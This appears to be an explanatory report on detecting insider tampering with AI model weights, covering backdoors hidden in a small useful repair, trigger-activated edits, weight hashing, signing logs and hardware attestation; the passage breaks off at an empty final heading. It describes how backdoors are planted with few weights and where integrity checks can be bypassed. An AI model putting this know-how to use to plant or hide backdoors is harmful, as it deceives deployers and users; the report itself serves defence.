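Language models can also write edits that improve a model. Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often reasoned endlessly without reaching an answer. The repair changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. A reviewer might reasonably trust such an edit because it is tiny and visibly works.

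*A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shows that this trust would be misplaced. Mendoza-Smith found new values for the same 130,188 weights that the repair had changed. These values kept the repair's benefit but also added a backdoor, which was meant to make the model begin its output with a harmless marker phrase when a particular tag followed the prompt.

It did so on 268 of 283 prompts with the tag and on none of the same prompts without it. In Mendoza-Smith's own runs, the altered repair scored 50.5% on MATH-500, compared with 51.5% for the unaltered repair and 7.7% for the unrepaired model. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, the altered repair answered 905 of 1,319 correctly and the unaltered one 892. Anyone who checked only for improvement in mathematics would have approved either version.

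The altered repair had weaknesses too. On a second set of prompts, a similar-looking tag set off the marker 17 times in 284, and Mendoza-Smith could not rule out a modest loss in the ability to follow instructions. But three fresh runs of the same procedure, which cost about $9 each, gave similar marker rates and scores.

Mendoza-Smith found the new values by numerical optimization rather than by asking a language model, so the result is no evidence that an AI editor would insert a backdoor unprompted. It does show that a list of the changed weights is weak evidence about what a change does, because the legitimate repair and the altered one would produce practically the same list.

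This matters especially for emergency fixes. An insider could propose a genuine repair to a fault, pass a review that measured the improvement, and have the company sign the resulting weights as its new reference. The deployed weights would then match that reference in later checks.

### Do direct edits leave clear traces?

Banerjee and Aarne gave tampering with weights a low priority because they expected it to be easy to detect. The experiments below bear on that expectation and are ordered by the share of weights changed.

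| Study and model | Weights changed | Share of the model | Effect | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, *SBFA*: Qwen3-14B | 1 (a single bit) | 0.000000007% | Model stops working | MMLU from 77% to 0% |
| Yu and colleagues: Llama-7B | 1 | 0.00000001% | Model stops working | Average score from 70.1% to 35.1% |
| Liu and colleagues: Llama-3.2-1B | 6,144 | 0.0005% | Positive reviews judged negative on cue | Within 1.7 points of the original |
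| Zeng and colleagues: Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 86,016 | 0.001% | Chosen command on cue | KL divergence of 0.0022 |
| Mendoza-Smith: Qwen3.5-0.8B | 130,188 | 0.016% | Marker phrase on cue | MATH-500 one point below the honest repair |
| Wang, Lu and Li: Qwen2.5-0.5B | 119,300 | 0.02% | Articles filed under sports on cue | Accuracy from 94.79% to 94.50% |

Banerjee and Aarne are right about the first two rows. They argued that random noise sharply raises a model's prediction error, and zeroing one super weight multiplied Llama-7B's perplexity by more than 200. Any company that tested the model at all would notice the damage.

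The backdoors are harder to detect. On text that the original model wrote, KL divergence equals the average rise in prediction error, so a value of 0.0022 means that perplexity goes up by about 0.2%. Converting a model to lower precision probably moves it by at least as much. An alarm sensitive enough to detect the edit would also be triggered by routine engineering.

The argument is even weaker if an insider edits the weights after the last training checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne rely on the error that developers record at each checkpoint, so someone would have to measure the error again to find even a large jump caused by a later edit.

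Their other example, zeros left behind by deleted weights, does not carry over either, because a backdoor edit replaces old values with new ones and need not leave any zeros. But direct edits still leave traces in the weights, which a company that watches only performance won't see. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy reveals every altered weight, however few there are. Even without a copy, a detector that Zeng and colleagues built flagged 91% of their edited models, along with about 10% of clean ones.

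### What the experiments leave open

The largest model in these backdoor experiments is Google's Gemma-4-31B, which Zeng and colleagues also edited successfully. In the experiments where language models wrote the edits, the target models had 3 billion weights or fewer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 90 times as many as Gemma-4-31B. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models.

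If the same approach worked at that scale, the edit would be an even smaller share of the weights, because its size depends on the hidden dimension, which grows much more slowly than the total number of weights. Seven neurons in a model with ten times the hidden dimension of Nemotron-Terminal-8B would have about 860,000 weights, or 0.00003% of 2.8 trillion. But nobody has shown that seven neurons would be enough. The trigger worked less often in the 27-billion-weight model than in the 8-billion-weight one, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Zeng and colleagues also worked with models that use all their neurons for every token. In a model like Kimi K3, each token passes through only a few of the 896 experts, so a neuron inside one expert would not be used in most predictions.

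Zeng and colleagues measured the main success rates by replaying recorded sessions, not by letting agents work freely. They checked whether the model predicted each token of the command when given the earlier tokens. A live agent has to produce the whole command itself, in the right format, and the software around it may require a person's approval before running it. The edited models did run freely on Terminal-Bench, but without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues leave tests of triggered models acting on their own to future work.

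The behaviors were also simple, with each edit producing a fixed command, a wrong label or a set phrase. The approach of Zeng and colleagues needs about one neuron for each token of output, so it suits short commands but would be poorly suited to creating a model that pursues someone's interests across many situations. None of these studies tried to create that kind of secret loyalty, and it is unknown how small an edit could do so.

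Heavy use could also expose a backdoor that testing missed, because users eventually type nearly every variation of its trigger. At a leakage rate of 1 in 100,000, a test of 2,000 sessions would miss the backdoor about 98% of the time, while a service handling ten million requests a day would produce around a hundred stray commands.

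## What does a hash of the weights prove?

A matching hash proves that a file is identical, bit for bit, to one that someone hashed earlier. It doesn't prove that the earlier file was safe or that the servers are running it. Small edits are hard to notice from a model's behavior, but a hash check detects them as easily as large ones. An insider could still avoid detection by changing the weights before the company records the hash or after it checks the file, or by replacing the recorded hash.

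### Why one flipped bit is enough

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. It takes the file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block with the result from the block before, so the final value depends on every bit. Flipping a single bit in the file changes about half the bits of the hash. The chance that an altered file produces the old hash is about 1 in 2^256, or 1 in 10^77, whether the insider flipped one bit, edited seven neurons or swapped the whole model.

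An insider could also deliberately search for an altered file with the same hash as the honest one. The search is easiest before the company has recorded anything, because the insider can then adjust both files. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) puts SHA-256's resistance to this kind of search at 128 bits, which means it would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

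A hash's sensitivity to small changes also makes a mismatch hard to interpret. A disk error that no user would notice changes the hash as thoroughly as a backdoor does, so someone still has to find out what changed.

### A hash tree over one terabyte

A single hash of the whole file gives no hint of where the change is. It is also slow to compute, because SHA-256 cannot start on a block until it has finished the one before. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves both problems. For a model of one terabyte (10^12 bytes), the steps are:

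1. Cut the file into pieces. At 8,192 bytes each, there are about 122 million of them.
2. Hash every piece separately. No piece depends on another, so thousands of processors can share the work.
3. Put the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves about 61 million. Repeat until only one hash, the root, remains. This takes 27 rounds.

Each hash above the bottom row comes from the two below it:

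parent = SHA-256(left hash followed by right hash)

Changing one bit changes the hash of the piece that contains it and every hash on the path up to the root, so comparing two 32-byte roots is as strict a test as comparing the two files.

To find the change, the company starts at the root and compares the two hashes below it with the stored ones. If the left one matches, the change is in the right half of the file, and the company repeats the comparison there. Each step halves the number of suspect pieces, so 27 steps narrow a terabyte to one 8,192-byte piece. At 16 bits per weight, that piece holds 4,096 weights, which the company can compare one by one with a trusted copy. If several pieces have changed, the company follows every branch that differs.

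This search works only if the company has kept the whole tree, which takes up about 7.8 gigabytes, less than 1% of the model's size. If the company kept only the root, it can learn only that something is different.

### Hashing on the GPU

Hashing a large model on an ordinary processor (CPU) takes long enough that a busy team might skip it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash GPT2-XL, an old OpenAI model that takes up 8.6 gigabytes. At the slowest speed, a terabyte would take about 50 minutes.

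Gan and Ghodsi proposed hashing the model on the GPU instead of the CPU, partly for speed. Newer systems can also load weights from storage straight into GPU memory, and a check on the CPU would force the weights to go through the CPU first. Gan and Ghodsi want a check that is fast enough to run before every use, and they cite the ByteDance sabotage case as a reason.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, gives each GPU thread one 8,192-byte piece to hash and then combines the hashes in pairs. Because the layers of a loaded model are scattered around GPU memory, they tried copying them into one continuous block, but this needed as much extra memory as the model itself. Hashing each layer separately needed only 54 extra megabytes for GPT2-XL and produced a hash for every layer, but it was usually the slowest method. Hashing the layers in place, with a lookup table to find them, also needed 54 extra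 megabytes and was usually the fastest.

The fastest method was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU, with the largest gain on GPT2-XL. SHA-256 gained less than the other hash functions because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The CPU in these tests hashed each model sequentially, so part of the gain comes from using a tree, which a CPU with many cores could also do. The Kimi K3 checkpoint is about 180 times the size of GPT2-XL.

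Spoczynski and Melara (2025) make a similar case in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* for models up to and beyond a terabyte. Their CPU figures are estimates and don't fully agree. They write that a model approaching a terabyte can take tens of minutes, but their estimate for a collection of 10,000 models implies 6 to 12 minutes per terabyte. NVIDIA advertises much higher speeds for its GPU hashing library when it computes thousands of hashes at once, which is how the bottom row of a hash tree is computed.

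| Hardware and source | Published figure | Implied time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, Gan and Ghodsi | 8.6 gigabytes in up to 26 seconds | About 50 minutes |
| CPU, Spoczynski and Melara | 500 terabytes in 50 to 100 hours | 6 to 12 minutes |
| GPU, Gan and Ghodsi | Up to 269 times as fast as their CPU | About 11 seconds |
| GPU, NVIDIA | Hundreds to thousands of gigabytes per second | From 10 seconds to less than 1 |

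The 11-second estimate depends on the slowest CPU time and the largest speedup belonging to the same hash function, which seems likely. No single GPU could hold the terabyte, but in a real deployment the GPUs would each hash their own share in parallel. Moving the data would then take longer than hashing it. Spoczynski and Melara put the link between a server's main memory and a GPU at 32 gigabytes per second, so a terabyte would take about 31 seconds to cross one link. Kimi K3 took 11 to 18 minutes to load in the deployments described earlier, so hashing on the GPU would add very little.

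Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. A company that serves its models on several brands of chip, as Anthropic does, would have to write equivalent code for the other chips or use CPUs to hash the weights deployed on them.

### Signatures and public logs

An insider who can replace the weights in storage can also replace a hash stored with them, but cannot forge a signature without the signing key.

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented it on behalf of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from a related group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the procedure. The signer hashes every file in the model, lists the files and hashes in a manifest,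 and signs the manifest. For very large files, the signer can hash portions separately. To verify the model, a user checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares each result with the manifest.

One signature over the whole manifest is safer than a signature on each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that with separate signatures, someone could combine correctly signed files that were never meant to go together. The manifest also covers files other than the weights, and in Red Hat's example, verification fails after someone deletes only a configuration file. Verification would still miss a changed system prompt unless the company stores the prompt among the signed files.

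Signing keys can leak, and a thief can use a stolen key for as long as people trust it. Sigstore, a free signing service that works with the OpenSSF standard, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a signing key to that identity. It then records the signing in a public log called Rekor. Anyone who verifies the model checks the signer's identity, the log entry and the files.

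The log is useful against insiders because it makes signatures public. An employee with valid credentials can still sign an altered model, but doing so leaves a dated entry under the company's name. A colleague who compares the log with the list of approved releases would find the extra entry, but the log doesn't help if nobody reads it. Google adds that a public log prevents a publisher from showing different users different versions of the record.

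Adoption of model signing has mostly come from sites where people download models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that automatically signs models on upload. Signing is more widely adopted for ordinary software. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) describes signed records of origin at several of the largest software registries, including npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. At npm, these records are now the default for one common way of publishing.

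These schemes protect someone who downloads another party's model. A company that serves its own model is both publisher and user, so it has to build the check into its own loading process. CoSAI recommends verifying the weights immediately before they are loaded from disk into memory. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that admits, quarantines or blocks each model based on its signatures and records, and logs every decision. The paper describes the design and a test plan but has no results yet. A company would also have to put live weight updates through this gate, because they are the one route that doesn't load from disk and would otherwise bypass the check.

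### The weights change after the check

A time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between checking something and using it. Spoczynski and Melara describe one for AI models, in which someone with access to GPU memory could alter the weights after the CPU verifies them, either before or while the model runs. They derive this threat from how the hardware is arranged and do not demonstrate it.

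In *Hands Off*, the security company Stealthium reports a laboratory test in which it ran a small model twice from the same checkpoint and asked the same question each time (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026). In one run, malware changed the weights in GPU memory, and the model gave an answer with a fundamentally different meaning, though the checkpoint on disk stayed the same. Stealthium sells GPU monitoring software meant to solve this problem, and the model had learned only a handful of answers. But other evidence also shows that weights in memory can change while the file stays the same. Popular serving programs have a documented feature for replacing weights in memory, and *GPUHammer* showed that bits in GPU memory can flip without any write to the file.

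Hashing on the GPU after loading, as Sentry does, detects tampering up to that moment. To detect later changes, the company has to repeat the hash while the model is in service. The overhead looks modest. At Sentry's best speed, a GPU holding 103 gigabytes of Kimi K3 would need a little over a second per check, which is about 4% of its time if the company checks every 30 seconds and 0.03% if it checks every hour. These figures are extrapolated from a much smaller model on an older GPU, and serving would probably slow down by more than these percentages because hashing competes with it for memory bandwidth.

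The company also needs reference hashes of the weights as loaded in memory, because these rarely match the file byte for byte. It has to load the approved file once on a machine it trusts and record the resulting hashes. It needs a separate set of hashes for each arrangement of GPUs it uses, and new ones after each approved update.

Hashing a random sample of pieces would be cheaper, but then the size of the edit matters again. If each check covers a random fraction f of the pieces, the chance of catching an edit that touches k pieces is

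P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If each check samples 1% of the pieces, a single flipped bit has a 1% chance of being in the sample, and the company would need about 300 checks to be 95% sure of finding it. The edit to seven neurons of Nemotron-Terminal-8B covers at least 21 pieces, so one check would catch it at least 19% of the time, and 15 checks would catch it about 96% of the time. Sampling is therefore suited to finding a backdoor that stays in place for days, while full hashes are better for finding smaller or more temporary changes.

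### Conversions need their own approval

Even a legitimate conversion to lower precision changes the hash of the weights file. CoSAI recommends a new signature for every version derived through conversion, fine-tuning or further training. The new signature identifies who approved the converted file, but it isn't evidence that the conversion made only the intended changes.

Sharif proposes a signed record for each conversion. It contains the hashes of the original and the result, the name and hash of the conversion tool, and the largest and average error in each layer. A company would reject any conversion whose errors exceeded a set limit. Sharif published the proposal as an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The draft expired in October 2026 and never became a standard.

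The first half of the record is valuable because it connects the converted file to the model the auditors tested. The error limits are weaker protection because conversion changes almost every weight slightly, and an edit made of similarly slight changes would stay within the limits. Sharif cites research in which an attack that planted malicious weights in converted models succeeded 88.7% of the time, and the models still passed all standard security checks.

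A stricter remedy is to make the conversion reproducible. A second team runs the same tool on the signed original, with the same settings but on its own machine, and compares hashes. If the hashes match, whoever ran the first conversion added no changes of their own, however small. This works only if the tool gives the same output each time. Simple rounding should do so. Methods that adjust the weights using sample data also need the same data, the same random seeds, and the same order of arithmetic operations.

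An altered conversion tool would produce the same altered model twice, so someone also has to review the tool's source code and sign the approved version. Nesbitt explains that the Linux distribution Debian builds programs from developers' source code on its own machines and signs the results, instead of distributing program files made on developers' computers. An AI company could likewise accept only conversions from a central machine that no individual engineer controls.

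### Before there is a reference

Weights change throughout training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with, but signing can still protect checkpoints stored while training is paused. If the company hashes a checkpoint on saving it and again when training resumes, any change to the stored file in between will produce a mismatch. Google recommends signing models during training and verifying them before every later use, but notes that this guarantees a trustworthy model only if nobody has compromised the training systems.

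To check the training steps themselves, an auditor would have to repeat some of them. The auditor would start from one signed checkpoint, rerun the training up to the next one and see whether the results match. Tan and colleagues list what the company would have to record for this, including the data and code versions, software environment, settings and random seeds.

Banerjee and Aarne worried that recording the weights at every step would take too much storage. Hashes largely avoid this problem. For a training run of 100,000 steps, a 32-byte hash per step takes 3.2 megabytes, while full copies of a one-terabyte model would take 100,000 terabytes. The company could store a hash for every step and a full copy only occasionally, and auditors could rerun the steps between two copies. A harder requirement is that the rerun reproduce every weight exactly, because a rounding difference in one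 weight changes the hash as much as sabotage would.

CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model after training ends but before the company publishes it. If the company signs the model only at publication, it would then be signing the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the hashes differ, someone has to explain why. Auditors should also hash the copy they tested and include the hash in their report, so that their findings apply to an exact set of weights.

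A hash cannot detect an edit made before the weights were first signed. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, makes the general point that a hash can confirm a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was ever the right file. Signatures have the same limit. In December 2024, attackers released malicious versions of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition package, through the project's own publishing system, and those versions carried valid signed records of origin. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen access token, had no such records. The difference helped investigators work out how each batch was released, but a user who checked only for a valid record would have accepted the first batch.

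Tan and colleagues also conclude that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. To find an edit that the company signed along with the model, a reviewer has to examine the weights themselves. The hash tree can help a little with later updates because it shows exactly which parts of the model a repair changed, so a reviewer can reject a repair that changes parts its author didn't declare.

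### Who holds the reference, the key and the checker

All these remedies fail if the insider can rewrite the approved hash. The simplest protection is to give copies of it to people the insider has no power over. Nobody can reconstruct weights from a 32-byte hash, so an outside auditor or a board member can hold a copy without risk of leaking the model.

A company that doesn't want a public log to reveal when it signs new models could keep a private log and regularly send its latest root to an outside witness. Transparency logs are themselves hash trees, so if the company later deleted or backdated an entry, its log would no longer match the root the witness has.

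The signing key needs similar care. Sharif suggests three levels of keys: a root key that lasts for years, keys for signing models that last for months, and keys on the serving machines that last for days or weeks. The root key stays inside tamper-resistant hardware, because anyone who obtained it could forge everything below it. Sentry instead copies the signing key into GPU memory for speed. That is convenient for a researcher signing a model, but risky on a machine that the suspected insider helps to run.

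Splitting the key means no one person can sign. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can approve a model, so an attacker would need to recruit three of them, and the company could still sign if two were ill or had lost their keys. Sigstore spread this responsibility among five keyholders, who signed its root of trust in 2021, according to Nesbitt. As with two-person approval, holders who all report to the same executive give weak protection against that executive. Also requiring an outsider's share for every signature would give stronger protection.

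Signing through login accounts makes key theft less likely, but security then depends more on the accounts and on Sigstore's own code. *No, not RSA-2048*, from the software security company Chainguard, describes a flaw in Sigstore that could give someone with one stolen login token permanent signing access. Chainguard found the flaw and published a remedy.

Someone who can modify the program that checks the hash can make it approve anything. A checker can also easily be useless without malice. A shortened code example in Spoczynski and Melara's paper computes the model's hash and marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with an expected value, and it checks signatures only if the user supplies the keys. The example was probably just simplified for print, but a company that copied it would have a check that any readable file could pass.

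Operators can protect the check by signing the checking program too, having a separate team run it, and occasionally testing it with a deliberately altered file. An outside checker can also send the machine a fresh random number to hash together with the weights, so the machine can't reuse an old result. A correct reply shows that the machine holds the approved weights, but not that it uses them to answer users.

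Sharif's draft would have servers sign every answer along with the hash of their weights. But the serving software fills in that hash, so an insider who controls the software could attach the approved hash to answers from any model. Preventing this requires hardware that measures the weights itself and signs the result. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposed standard that would tie weights to approved hardware in this way, although the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

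## Can secure hardware prove which weights are running?

Secure hardware can prove that a server started with approved software. That software can then refuse to load weights whose hashes don't match the approved ones. Together, these checks are good evidence of which weights a server loaded, but weaker evidence of what happens to the weights afterwards. They can also fail against an insider who can approve new software or physically open the server.

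### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets a second machine, the verifier, check what a server is running without trusting the server's operator. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the process on NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a white paper on running models inside enclaves, describes the final step, releasing a decryption key.

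1. NVIDIA burns a secret key into each chip during manufacturing. Nobody can change the key, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
2. As the chip starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware (its built-in software) and records a hash of it, called a measurement. The chip combines its secret key with some of these measurements to make a second key for signing reports.
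3. The verifier asks for a report and includes a fresh random number, so that the server can't send an old one. The chip replies with a signed list of measurements of its firmware and settings.
4. The verifier traces the signature back through a chain of certificates to NVIDIA and asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with a signed list of approved values. A single mismatch fails the check.
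5. If everything matches, a key server releases the key that decrypts the model. It encrypts this key so that only the server that sent the report can read it.

The last step makes attestation more than an alarm, because a server that fails the check cannot decrypt the weights at all.

The CPU goes through a similar process for the operating system and the serving software. Some designs use a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that keeps a running hash of everything the machine loads at startup:

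new value = hash(old value followed by the hash of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they load, so software that loads later cannot erase the record of what loaded before it.

However, none of the GPU's measurements covers the model. A genuine GPU with approved firmware would pass the check even if someone had loaded edited weights onto it, so the weights need a separate check.

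### Bringing the GPUs inside

The CPU part of the enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine, which runs a complete operating system in memory that the host machine's administrators cannot read or alter. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Large models run mainly on GPUs, so NVIDIA added a confidential computing mode that extends this protection to the GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys, encrypt the data that passes between them and check it for tampering. Recent chips can also encrypt the links between GPUs in the same server.

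The weights still sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, because the GPU has to compute with them. A firewall in the chip blocks the host from reading or writing that memory, so an insider who administers the host can no longer edit the weights there directly.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read the GPU's control registers from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA does not publicly document what those registers do. They also found that some management messages between the CPU and GPU were only partly encrypted. Someone controlling the host could not change the commands in these messages but might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and did not show that either weakness would let anyone change weights. They could not assess every path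 that data takes because much of NVIDIA's software is closed-source.

### The cost in speed

In early measurements, confidential mode slowed GPUs by a few percent. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100 GPUs processed 4–8% less text in this mode, and that the loss was smaller when the GPU handled more requests at once or longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

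*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with and without the protection on a server with eight B200s, a later NVIDIA chip.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| 8-billion-weight model, one GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| 72-billion-weight model, one GPU, patched software | About 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
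| 229-billion-weight model, four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| The same model, eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large loss in the first row comes mostly from waiting. In confidential mode, the software can no longer copy each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one, so the GPU sits idle. Every command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer. In another test, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of writing an answer:

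185 commands × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per step

That cut output from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179. Bundling commands and patching the software remove most of both delays. On larger systems, the remaining slowdown comes mainly from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. They used a single server, whose eight GPUs have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. The Kimi K3 checkpoint takes up 1.56 terabytes, so a model of that size would need a second server, and they did not measure traffic between servers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development that the research organization FAR.AI co-hosted, describes current systems as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several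 terabytes.

### Putting the weights into the measurement

Startup measurements don't cover the weights because the server loads them later. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models inside enclaves, built a tool called Modelwrap to solve this. At startup, Modelwrap measures the approved hash of the weights and the program that will enforce that hash.

Modelwrap packs the weights and their configuration files into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a hash tree over them. The tree's 32-byte root goes into the startup command of the enclave's operating system. The hardware measures that command, so the attestation includes the root before the server reads any weights.

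When the serving software reads the weights, the operating system hashes each block and checks it against the tree. If a block differs by even one bit, the software gets an error instead of the data. The serving software needs no changes. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to protect their system files.

The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image. Each hash covers 128 entries in the row below, so four rows are enough even for Kimi K2, which is 554 gigabytes. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to prepare that image, and has to do this only once per version. In Tinfoil's tests on fast disks, reading the weights took about 80% longer with the checks on. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the checks stop and the model runs at full speed.

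This also helps with weights that the serving software rearranges or converts while loading. The attestation covers the file, the software that converts it and the settings in the startup command. If all of these are approved, and the conversion always gives the same result, the weights in memory should be the intended ones.

A company doesn't have to publish its weights to use this method. An auditor could compute the root from the copy they tested, and anyone could then compare it with the root in the server's attestation. Customers who can't see the weights could at least tell whether the model had changed since the audit.

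### Secrecy and integrity in Anthropic's design

The white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) has a different main goal, which is to keep weights and users' data secret. In its design, the weights stay encrypted in storage, and only an attested enclave can obtain the decryption key.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design the company was exploring for its own servers. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine, where it decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips. The loader runs only code signed by Anthropic's build system, and several engineers must review that code before it is signed. Most of the serving software runs outside this virtual machine, so engineers can change it often without gaining access to the weights. Anthropic described the work as early research.

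The design protects the loader's code from tampering but only partly protects the weights. Encryption methods such as AES-GCM, which the white paper mentions, detect changes to encrypted data, so the stored weights would fail to decrypt if someone without the key altered them. But an insider who prepares models for deployment could edit the weights before encrypting them. The loader would accept the edited weights because it is a general-purpose program whose measurement is the same whichever model it loads.

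Secrecy also doesn't guarantee that the protected model is answering. The serving software outside the loader can't read the weights, but it could send a user's question to another model. To protect integrity as well, the loader would have to check the weights against an attested hash, as Modelwrap does, and the user would need proof that the answer came from that loader.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the weights of the most dangerous models inside enclaves from the start of training, where even the company that owns them cannot access them. They aim to prevent theft, but this would also give insiders far fewer chances to edit the weights before the company records a reference.

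### Rechecking samples in a CPU enclave

AFTUNE, the system presented in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, needs an enclave only on a CPU. The model runs on ordinary GPUs, and the enclave checks parts of the computation afterwards. This suits companies whose AI chips lack a confidential mode.

AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks and records the numbers that pass from one block to the next as the model answers a request. The operator must commit to hashes of these numbers before learning which blocks the client will check. To check a block, the enclave first compares the hash of the block's weights with the trusted hash. It then reruns the block on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output, allowing small differences because different chips round differently.

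With four layers per block, recording slowed Llama-3.1-8B by 4% and took up less than a megabyte per request. Checking one block took 12.5 seconds. For Qwen3-14B, the slowdown was 7% and a check took 27 seconds.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and therefore eight such blocks. If an insider edited one layer, checking one random block per request would land on the edited block one time in eight. After 23 requests, the chance of having checked that block at least once is about 95%:

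1 − (7/8)^23 ≈ 0.95

Checking the altered block may not be enough. If the enclave is given the approved weights but different weights produced the user's answer, the hash will still match. The change can then be detected only if the recomputed numbers differ from the original ones by more than the tolerance. Two published backdoor methods caused large differences in AFTUNE's tests, but each changed four layers. The tests included no edit as small as the seven-neuron one described earlier, which barely changes the model's predictions when its trigger is absent.

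The tolerance is also too loose at 16-bit precision, where ordinary rounding differences were sometimes as large as deliberate changes that altered the model's answer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore recommends at least 32 bits for checking inference. Companies usually serve large models at 16 bits or fewer, so following this advice would at least double the memory the weights need.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

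*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclave technology, explains that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". If approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker run commands inside the enclave, the attestation stays valid while the attacker exploits the flaw. Intended features can cause the same problem. Some software, such as vLLM, can replace a running model's weights, and the startup measurements are the same whether or not someone later does this. The approved settings have to turn such features off or restrict them to signed updates.

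Neither the hardware's measurement nor Modelwrap's disk check rechecks the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory, so both would miss later changes there. Repeatedly hashing the weights in GPU memory could catch such changes, and running the hashing program inside the enclave would keep the host's administrators from altering it or faking its results.

The hardest insider to stop is one who can approve new measurements, because the verifier only checks the server's measurements against a list of approved ones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the key server's access policy can in effect decrypt the model. The same person could approve an altered loader. The company also has to remove old versions from the list when it finds flaws in them, or an attacker could start one that the key server still trusts.

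The list should need approval from several people, for the same reasons that the signing keys do. The white paper also recommends reproducible builds, in which a second party compiles the reviewed source code and confirms that the result exactly matches the approved program. Otherwise, someone who controls the build system could add changes that no reviewer saw. Anthropic was also exploring key servers run by independent parties. If an outsider had to approve each new measurement before releasing a key, even an executive could not approve a measurement alone.

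### Apple's public list of approved software

The list is public in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024 and which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promised to publish the software of every production build and to record it in a log that nobody can rewrite (quoted in Willison, 2024). According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match an entry in the log can read it.

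The check therefore happens on the customer's phone, out of reach of the employees who run the servers. An insider could still approve a malicious build but would leave a record of it, as with a public signing log. Here, outside researchers could also inspect the software.

This protects the weights only if the measurements also cover the model files, and Apple's promise is about software. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, relays doubts about how much of its machine-learning software Apple would open to inspection. Trail of Bits researchers had also demonstrated an attack that swaps a model's weights as the model loads.

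Apple's system now extends beyond its own hardware. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Apple moved Siri to a custom version of Google's Gemini running on NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the safeguards for running the system in Google's data centers. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine it uses. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation based on keys from at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key should not be enough to fake a report.

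### When someone can open the server

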